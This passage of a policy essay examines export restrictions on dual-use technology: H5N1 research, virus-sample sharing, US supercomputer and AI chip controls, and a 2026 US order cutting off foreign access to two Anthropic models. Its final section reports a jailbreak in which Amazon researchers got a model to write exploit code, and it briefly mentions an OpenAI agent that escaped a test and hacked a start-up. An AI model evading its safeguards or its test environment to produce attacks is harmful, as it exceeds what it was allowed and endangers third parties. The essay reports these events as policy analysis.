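The Dutch government had the legal power that the American board lacked. European Union rules require a licence to export dual-use technology, and Dutch officials decided that sending Fouchier's paper to an American journal was an export. According to van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, they saw this as the only instrument they had. In April 2012 Fouchier announced that he would not apply for a licence, "as we are convinced we do not need one" (CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). He risked up to six years in prison if he published without one. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence the same month.

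Erasmus went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed the export licence. The rules exempt basic research, and Fouchier described his work as basic, though at other times he presented it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. On 20 September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015) explains that an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015 only because Erasmus already had its licence and therefore had no case. The judges never settled whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper, and researchers generally assumed that they still had to ask for one.

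The licence was also poorly suited to controlling who could read the research. In an interview with Arms Control Law, van der Bruggen said that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although people all over the world could read it within minutes. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a small permanent board to advise on such research. The government declined, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices were part of the government and so not independent. Indonesians and Egyptians would still have had no say in an independent Dutch board.

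In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous microbes in its federal laboratories, the United States paused new funding for certain experiments on influenza and two other viruses. If a funder decides before an experiment whether it should go ahead, nobody has to hide the results afterwards. This seems better than arguing over a finished paper, though it leaves the decision to the country that funds the research.

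### Knowledge and the people most at risk

H5N1 was killing people in Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam, not in the United States or the Netherlands. If the two papers could help laboratories recognise dangerous changes in the virus, the laboratories near infected poultry needed them most. Countries with outbreaks had also supplied the viruses that the research began with. Seven months before the board's first vote, the WHO's members had adopted a framework that required the WHO's own laboratories to report their analyses of a sample to the country that sent it. The framework did not settle what a university had to disclose. Still, a health ministry that had shared samples on those terms would have had reason to feel cheated if Americans then decided whether its scientists could read the results.

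The board's plan to share the details with those who needed them would have partly answered this complaint, but it would have left Indonesian virologists dependent on whoever kept the list of approved readers. This dependence would have been domination in Pettit's sense unless published criteria and a right of appeal limited the keeper's discretion. Giving the countries with outbreaks a say in running the list would also have helped.

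A strong argument for restricting publication is that the people most at risk from bird flu are also most at risk from misuse of the research. If someone released a pandemic virus, countries with few hospitals and little vaccine would probably suffer worst. A farmer in Java therefore has an interest in her government's scientists having the details and in terrorists not having them. Full publication would make the details available to both. Her country's high risk gives it a strong claim to take part in the decision, but doesn't settle what the decision should be.

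The case for withholding also depends on how long it would keep the findings from spreading. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and other virologists could have pursued the same question. Bostrom's imaginary ban on nuclear physics has the same problem. A delay might still have been useful if governments had used it to prepare vaccines, but nobody had committed to doing so.

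### Restriction by a weaker state

Indonesia was also a restricting state, because it withheld virus samples that foreigners needed. A laboratory in Hanoi that cannot get a sample is no better off when the government withholding it is poor. That is a reason to apply the same standards to Indonesia, although its defenders could say that standards meant to check the powerful should not apply to a poor country using the only leverage it has.

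The same standards can still lead to different verdicts on weak and powerful states. Buchanan and Keohane ask whether a feasible alternative would do significantly better, and a weak state usually has fewer alternatives. Indonesia also had much less power over others than a country that makes most of the world's vaccine, because it could not stop anyone from collecting H5N1 elsewhere. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* recounts how Brazil's laws on genetic resources obstructed access to Zika virus samples in 2016, until the virus reached Puerto Rico and American researchers could get it there. A government that controls a mineral industry, as China does with rare earths, can restrict access for longer.

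Indonesia stated its self-interested purpose fairly openly, unlike the Brussels powers in 1890, so the charge of pretext is weak. But it also could not defend the harm by saying it had averted a danger. Withholding flu samples increased a risk, whereas an export control on nerve agents is supposed to reduce one. The refusal was closer to a strike than to a safety measure, and it is fair to ask whether Indonesia provided for emergencies, as striking hospital workers are expected to do.

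Indonesia could in principle have done the equivalent by allowing its samples to be used to track the virus but not to develop products, a distinction Fidler draws. It could reply that people had already sought patents on the network's samples without consent, so it had no reliable way to keep the two uses separate. That reply was good in 2006 but weaker after May 2007, when the WHO's members had agreed to negotiate, although sending all the samples would have removed much of the pressure on them to reach a deal.

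In February 2007 Indonesia signed an agreement on bird flu vaccine with Baxter, an American company. This made Indonesia seem more interested in getting a better deal for itself than in championing poor countries. But a government can do both, and the 2011 framework benefited many countries besides Indonesia.

The best argument for Indonesia's refusal to share its H5N1 samples is that it worked. Experts had warned for years that poor countries would get little pandemic vaccine, but rich countries did not agree to a binding system until a poor country withheld samples. The refusal did little harm because no H5N1 pandemic came in the meantime. The next government to try it may be less lucky, and Indonesia's success gives others a reason to bargain before they share.

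### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, extends the exchange to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers are to give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their output of vaccines, drugs and tests, with at least 10 per cent of output donated. The negotiators left the rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, without which the agreement cannot take effect. The United States, home to some of the largest vaccine makers, has left the WHO.

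WHO members failed to finish the annex by May 2026 and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. Under the African countries' model, a state would keep control of its samples and raw data, and users would accept binding obligations before getting access. The European Union's model would build on existing laboratories and databases and offer several routes of access. Both include binding contracts, but the EU and other industrialised countries warn that applying full obligations from the earliest research could slow the work, burden small companies and drive users out of the system.

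Those who hold virus samples may be losing some of their bargaining power, because manufacturers can often work without a physical sample by using the virus's genetic sequence, which is easy to copy. Pakistan's delegate answered in November that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely and lawful access (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

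At the September talks, many countries, most of them rich, wanted states to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. The members could not agree to make sharing a legal duty. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, another report for Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) quotes a delegate from a developing country who said "we will not be able to take obligations" to share as long as rich countries objected to access contracts and early benefits.

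Indonesia, speaking for a group of 33 mostly developing countries, said at the opening of the November round that no country wanted its response to the next pandemic "to depend on charity". The round ended on 13 November with the annex unfinished. The members again promised to complete it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

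## Advanced AI chips: export limits by country

Indonesia would have lost its hold over H5N1 samples once the virus appeared in a more cooperative country. Advanced AI chips are harder to get elsewhere because only a handful of companies can make them. Since 2022 the United States has used its influence over those companies to decide which countries may buy the chips in large quantities. Buyers can use the same chips to read hospital scans, train a chatbot or help an army design weapons, and a seller cannot reliably tell in advance which use a buyer intends.

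### India's refused supercomputer

The United States had tried similar export limits on supercomputers. In 1987 India, which had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, asked to buy a Cray X-MP, one of the fastest computers in the world. The American government refused because the machine could also help design weapons, but it did sell India a less powerful Cray for weather forecasting.

The Indian government soon set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it 375 million rupees and three years to build a machine that could do a billion calculations a second. The centre unveiled the PARAM 8000 in 1991 and later sold PARAM machines to universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and to research institutes in Russia, for about $350,000 each when most Crays cost millions. An official of the US Chamber of Commerce called this a "horror story" for American business and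 for non-proliferation. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, thought the export policy was vindicated because it had forced India to build its own machines.

The refusal explains PARAM's budget and timing better than India's ability to build it. Another Indian laboratory had started a parallel computer in 1986, before the refusal, and had it running that December. Computer design was also changing. Cray used a few very fast custom processors, while PARAM linked many cheap British transputers, which the American embargo did not cover, according to Geospatial World. Indian engineers would probably have built parallel machines without the refusal, but with less money and urgency. Without the British chips, they might have needed many more years.

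By April 1995 India required an export licence for parallel supercomputers of its own.

### Countries sorted by computing speed

American officials had to keep changing their definition of a supercomputer. They measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in September 1993 they raised the threshold from 195 to 2,000. In October 1995 President Clinton announced a new policy, based largely on a Stanford study, *Building on the Basics* (1995), that sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy almost any computer without a licence, and a large second group needed a licence only for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. About fifty countries, including India, China, Russia and Israel, needed one above 7,000 for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military ones. Iran, North Korea and a few others could buy practically nothing.

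The 7,000 MTOPS limit was based on a judgement about what officials could enforce. GAO (1998), a report by the American government's auditors, summarises the study's reasoning that controls below that speed would cost too much, become less and less effective, and damage the credibility of export controls in general. This was sensible, but the limit did not reflect how dangerous slower computers could be, since the United States had designed its own hydrogen bombs on computers far slower than 2,000 MTOPS.

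PARAM did not make India permanently independent. In November 2025, India's fastest computer on the TOP500 list of the world's supercomputers ranked 188th and used chips from Nvidia, an American company.

### Why a few companies can block supply

A country cut off from AI chips today has no substitute comparable to the British transputer. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Two South Korean companies and one American company supply almost all the fast memory.

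The American government can regulate foreign companies through its foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Practically every advanced chip fits that description. A Taiwanese factory that ignored the rule could lose the American tools it depends on. The Netherlands and Japan also agreed in 2023 to restrict exports of their own chipmaking machines. Because so few countries control this equipment, some people think a few states could enforce a worldwide limit on AI.

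On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that calculated just as fast but stayed under the limit by communicating with one another more slowly. The bureau closed this gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the bureau wanted to stop China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20.

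The newer rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing of advanced AI chips to the whole world. Officials worried that Chinese companies were getting chips through third countries, and that frontier AI might move to places where the United States had little influence. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* sets out the rule's licence requirement and its exceptions. In effect, the rule divided countries into three groups. Buyers in the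 United States and eighteen close allies could get chips freely. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. Every other country, including Switzerland, Poland, Brazil and India, had a cap on the chips it could get.

The cap was 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so India could have bought about 50,000 of them, or about 22,000 of the newer Nvidia B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. The cap did not apply to every route by which chips could reach India.

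| Route into India | Limit, in H100s or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 a year for each buyer, outside the cap |
| Ordinary licences | About 50,000 for the whole country |
| Ordinary licences after a security agreement with Washington | About 100,000 for the whole country |
| An Indian company that Washington has approved | About 320,000 by the end of 2027 |
| An American or allied company that Washington has approved | 7 per cent of that company's AI computing power worldwide |

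The ordinary cap was the same for every country in the middle tier, so India, with 1.4 billion people, was allowed as many chips as Iceland, with 400,000. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 H100s at one site in Memphis, twice that cap.

The rule restricted Indian ownership of chips more than Indian use of them. If Microsoft had the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide, it could have put 70,000 in India and rented them to Indian companies. An Indian company could have bought more than 70,000, but only after American officials approved its security. Either way, India's access would have depended on a foreign government's continuing goodwill, which is domination in Pettit's sense.

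The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations (*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and partner governments (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

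### Chips for China, for a share of the money

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling even the H20 to China. It reversed the ban that summer, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. On 8 December Trump announced that China could also buy the much more powerful H200 and AMD's equivalent in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

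Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told Congress that Trump asked for 50 per cent of the company's China chip sales, Huang suggested 15, and Trump settled on 25 (Cameron, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, 2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as an import tariff. Chips made in Taiwan must go to an American laboratory for testing before they continue to China, and the tariff applies when they enter the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff and the new export policy use the same performance thresholds.

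The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials began reviewing applications to export chips to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming refusal. Exporters had to certify that American customers would not wait longer for their chips, and that China and Macau would receive no more than half as many of each product as customers in the United States. The bureau kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies in third countries, so on paper a Chinese company had a better chance of getting an H200 for Shanghai than for Kuala Lumpur.

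Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the bureau approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that these licences are marked "Approved, not shipped" in the records.

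By then, China's government was also restricting the chips. The first H200s arrived in August 2026 under Chinese import licences, also granted case by case, when domestic chips already dominated the market (James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan (2026), *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*), so the fee can have raised very little so far.

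### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies do not need to import chips if they can rent them abroad over the internet. On 19 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted such rentals too, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

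The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting colleagues. Wang (2026) notes in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that this gives the secretary a lot of discretion over which buyers face extra safeguards. Governments that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export control system.

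The bureau issued the rule without first consulting the public (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Singapore's government was reviewing the rule after the announcement (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers*, 2026). The rule finally repealed the Diffusion Rule but restored licensing for some of the same middle-tier countries.

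### American exports and Chinese rare earths

The United States is also trying to sell more AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes complete packages of chips, data systems, models and applications and offers foreign buyers help with financing. One stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. In November 2025 the department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each for state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The bureau's announcement of the November 2026 restrictions, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), still described the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology".

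China also controls a bottleneck, because it refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, car motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it added five more and claimed control over some foreign products that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this to the reach the United States had long claimed over semiconductors.

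China suspended its October rare earth controls for a year as part of a deal with Trump, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The April licences remain in place. China has also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but not its ban on dual-use exports to the American military. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a Chinese researcher says the controls protect national security and help prevent instability. He also calls the suspension a sign of goodwill, which is easier to explain if the controls are a bargaining tool than if they are a safety measure.

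### What the controls have achieved

Smuggling has weakened the controls, though nobody knows by how much. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He no longer denied it when Congress questioned him in December 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Members of Congress are investigating Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion. Some of the chips from those deals may have gone to China.

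Chinese factories have not fully replaced the missing imports. In June 2025 the head of the American export bureau told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 of them that year. Other analysts thought it could make several times as many. If the official figure was right, the number of chips the bureau approved for sale to China within the next six months was more than four times Huawei's yearly output. China began trying to make its own chips well before 2022, just as India began work on parallel computers before the Cray refusal, but the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy domestic chips.

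The research group Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Export controls may explain part of this gap. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, trained a widely admired model on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits, and its founder has said that chip bans are a bigger problem for the company than money. But Chinese developers were behind before 2022, and comparing models cannot show how far behind they would be with unlimited chips. The value of a seven-month delay depends on what governments and others do with it, such as repairing vulnerable software before attackers get better tools.

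Computing power is much less evenly distributed than talent. In a 2025 survey of large AI clusters, which covered only a minority of the world's total, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance and China had 15 per cent. Researchers at Oxford found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries. Outside China, export controls did not create this pattern, since most countries lacked the money and electricity to approach a cap of 50,000 chips. The caps would mainly have affected richer or larger middle-tier countries that were about to build AI data centres.

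### Preventing harm or keeping a lead

American officials have said openly that they want a technological lead. Three weeks before the October 2022 rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The January 2026 rule starts from the need to maintain American "technological superiority". In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". This openness differs from the Brussels ban on firearms, which probably rested on a pretext.

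The design of the January rule also suggests that the American lead over China matters for its own sake. China may have up to half as many of a given chip as Americans buy, so if American purchases rise from one million to two million, China's limit rises from 500,000 to one million. But the number of chips Americans buy does not change how useful a chip in China is for designing a pathogen. A limit meant to prevent that kind of harm would depend on what the chips could do and what safeguards the buyer had.

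A defender of the limits can answer that a military lead is itself a form of protection, because countries lose wars to stronger enemies and a government trying to avoid defeat has to care about relative strength. This is true, and it makes safety and advantage harder to separate than critics often assume. The November rule lists weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons and cyber-espionage among the dangers. It exempts systems that recommend products or videos because they pose less of a threat. An official who only wanted to hurt Chinese companies would have had little reason to include that exemption.

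The aim of the controls still affects their legitimacy, because the two aims give excluded states different reasons to comply. Brazil has its own reasons to keep AI from helping terrorists make a virus. It has no comparable reason to help the United States stay ahead of China, and might prefer two rival suppliers to one. On Raz's account, the controls could therefore have authority over Brazil only where they reduce dangers Brazil ought to care about. Chinese officials could accept limits on helping terrorists for the same reason. They could hardly accept a rule meant to keep China weaker, and the United States would not accept such a rule aimed at itself.

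A restriction meant to keep a lead also has no natural end, because each Chinese advance becomes a reason to tighten it.

The exemption for American-owned companies in the five countries is harder to judge. American courts can punish an American company that passes on its chips, so the exemption may reflect a real difference in risk. But it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over a careful Brazilian competitor. The bureau could have offered the same exemption to any company that passed an independent audit.

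### Selling the restricted good

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, objected to the first revenue deal, saying export controls "aren't bargaining chips". Cameron reports that Krishnamoorthi's colleague Gregory Meeks made a similar complaint about national security after Huang's testimony in December 2026.

The 25 per cent fee creates a problem for the security argument however dangerous the chips are. If officials would have approved the sales without it, either they think the chips are safe enough or they see some other benefit in selling them, and the fee is simply a tax. If they would have refused, they accepted a risk to the public in exchange for revenue. Governments sometimes charge for risky activities, as they tax cigarettes, and a fee could in principle pay for the damage or for protection against it. But officials would then have to estimate the damage and spend the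 money accordingly, whereas a president and a seller negotiated this fee.

The best defence of selling the H200 to China is that the sales would serve security even without the 25 per cent fee. They might keep Chinese developers using American chips and deprive Huawei of customers, while the United States keeps its best chips for itself. That may be right, but it is an argument about keeping a lead, and the fee makes Huawei's chips more attractive. The argument also conflicts with the claim that the H200 is too dangerous for China to have. Until January 2026 the bureau presumed that it should refuse these exports, and it did not publish evidence that the chips had become less dangerous.

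In the invented example of three states, the restricting state paid the excluded state for going without the technology. Here, the excluded state's companies pay the restricting state for permission to buy it. A restricting state that earns money this way has a reason to sell permission while the danger remains, and to keep the restriction after the danger has passed, since nobody pays for permission to buy unrestricted goods.

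### A state's right not to trade

Defenders of the chip controls can accept much of this and still deny that the United States owes anyone an explanation. A government's first duty is to its own citizens. If it let a rival buy chips that later guided missiles at American ships, it would have failed them, even if the sale was fair to China. States also have a general right to choose their trading partners, so nobody in China or Brazil has a claim on chips that an American company designed, just as the American military has no claim on Chinese magnets.

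The case for refusing to sell advanced chips is strong because, unlike the holds on vaccines and water equipment for Iraq, the chip controls do not normally deprive civilians of things they need to survive. But the right to refuse has limits, since a state may have promised to trade. China complained to the World Trade Organization about the chip controls in December 2022, and the United States relied on the exception in trade law for essential security interests.

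The right not to trade is also much narrower than the controls. It allows the United States to keep American chips at home, but it does not justify requiring a Taiwanese manufacturer to get American permission to sell to a Chinese customer, or imposing import restrictions on Malaysia if it tolerates data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. A defender of the controls can say that American tools come with conditions, and that a manufacturer that rejects the conditions can buy other tools, but this is less persuasive because no other tools exist. The US government's duty to protect its citizens gives it a reason to want Malaysia's cooperation, but Malaysia's government also has a duty to its own citizens, some of whom work in the country's data centres.

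If the right not to trade settles the matter, it does so for China as well. When China claimed control over foreign products containing its rare earths in October 2025, the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called it a "global supply-chain power grab". He had a point, because a German carmaker should not need Beijing's permission to sell a motor to France. But the same reasoning applies to a Taiwanese factory that needs Washington's permission. The United States could reply that its rules target military dangers, while China was retaliating in a trade dispute. The timing of China's April controls supports that reply, but the 25 per cent fee weakens it.

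If the United States wants other countries to enforce its controls, it needs a better argument than its right to choose its customers. It could publish the evidence of diversion for each of the five countries, set conditions for removing them from the list and let their governments challenge the findings before an independent panel. For now, a Malaysian data centre owner can send the bureau a comment by 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

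## The June 2026 order barring foreigners from two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide that night, and the department withdrew the order eighteen days later. An AI developer can cut off most of its users within hours, whereas an AI chip already in a Brazilian data centre will keep working even if the American government regrets the sale.

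### From selective release to shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Such a model can help defenders repair flaws before anyone exploits them, but it can also help attackers break in. According to Fortune (2026), the company warned that this ability made the model too risky to distribute widely. Anthropic gave the model only to organisations it selected, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) puts their number at roughly 200, including the US government.

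Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model, followed on 9 June. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that passed risky cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. At 5:21 the next afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", in the United States or abroad, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered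 Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out all of them.

| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A few organisations that Anthropic chose | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 American organisations that the government approved | No customers |
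| 1 July | The approved organisations, with wider access under discussion | The public |

*US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the approvals of 26 June also covered the foreign employees of Anthropic and of the approved organisations. Four days later Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. He reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

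### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his first letter, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Other officials did give reasons. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one said that another company had claimed to have jailbroken the model and that Anthropic would not pause its release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

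Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a different account, describing the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the Amazon researchers had got the model to write code exploiting one flaw, but that every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same code.

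Anthropic had an interest in this version, since it was losing sales while preparing to offer shares to the public. It had some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that caused the alarm was misleading.

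The comparison with weaker models shows that the Amazon researchers had extracted nothing new from Fable 5, but it proves less than Anthropic suggests. Officials could still reasonably have worried that someone would use a similar method to extract something worse, because Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. Anthropic itself thought it likely that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that broadly defeats such safeguards.

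The June order may also have had a motive besides safety. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

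The government's later conduct mostly supports him. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the department then lifted the controls. The colonial powers, by contrast, tried to tighten their ban on firearms after the First World War. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A grudge against Anthropic would not explain that request, though it might explain why officials lost patience with the company so quickly.

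### The legal device

American export regulations let the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular item. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, and the bureau need not publish it or invite comments. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

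The ban on foreigners inside the United States relied on the idea of a deemed export. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to an Indian colleague there, the law treats this as an export to India. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so a French citizen with a green card could lawfully have used Fable 5 during the ban, but one on a work visa could not.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports about the models gave the department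 some factual basis for fearing that they would reach such services. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using those grounds against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet is an export, because the model's weights stay on Anthropic's machines. The bureau itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked that power.

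Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether the department might reply that access to a model gives away part of the technology. A rival can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form that computers run, is not a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

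Rozenshtein suggests another argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and a model's answer about how to carry out a cyberattack might qualify. This argument would cover dangerous answers but not harmless ones, such as help with a tax return. A ban on all use would then make sense only as a precaution, in case Anthropic's filters failed to stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters did stop them.

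On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a California company with software developers in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government withdrew the order without giving up the power it had claimed, and no court has ruled on whether it had that power.

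In July a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test and hacked a start-up (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). The same month, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models. The bureau's rule on data centres with Chinese customers is separate from the issue of foreigners using American models.

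### What allies lost

Few foreign politicians had paid much attention to Fable 5 before the order cut off foreign access to it. The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that such models raise serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). In France, the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.", and the conservative Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be unplugged overnight. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using the model.

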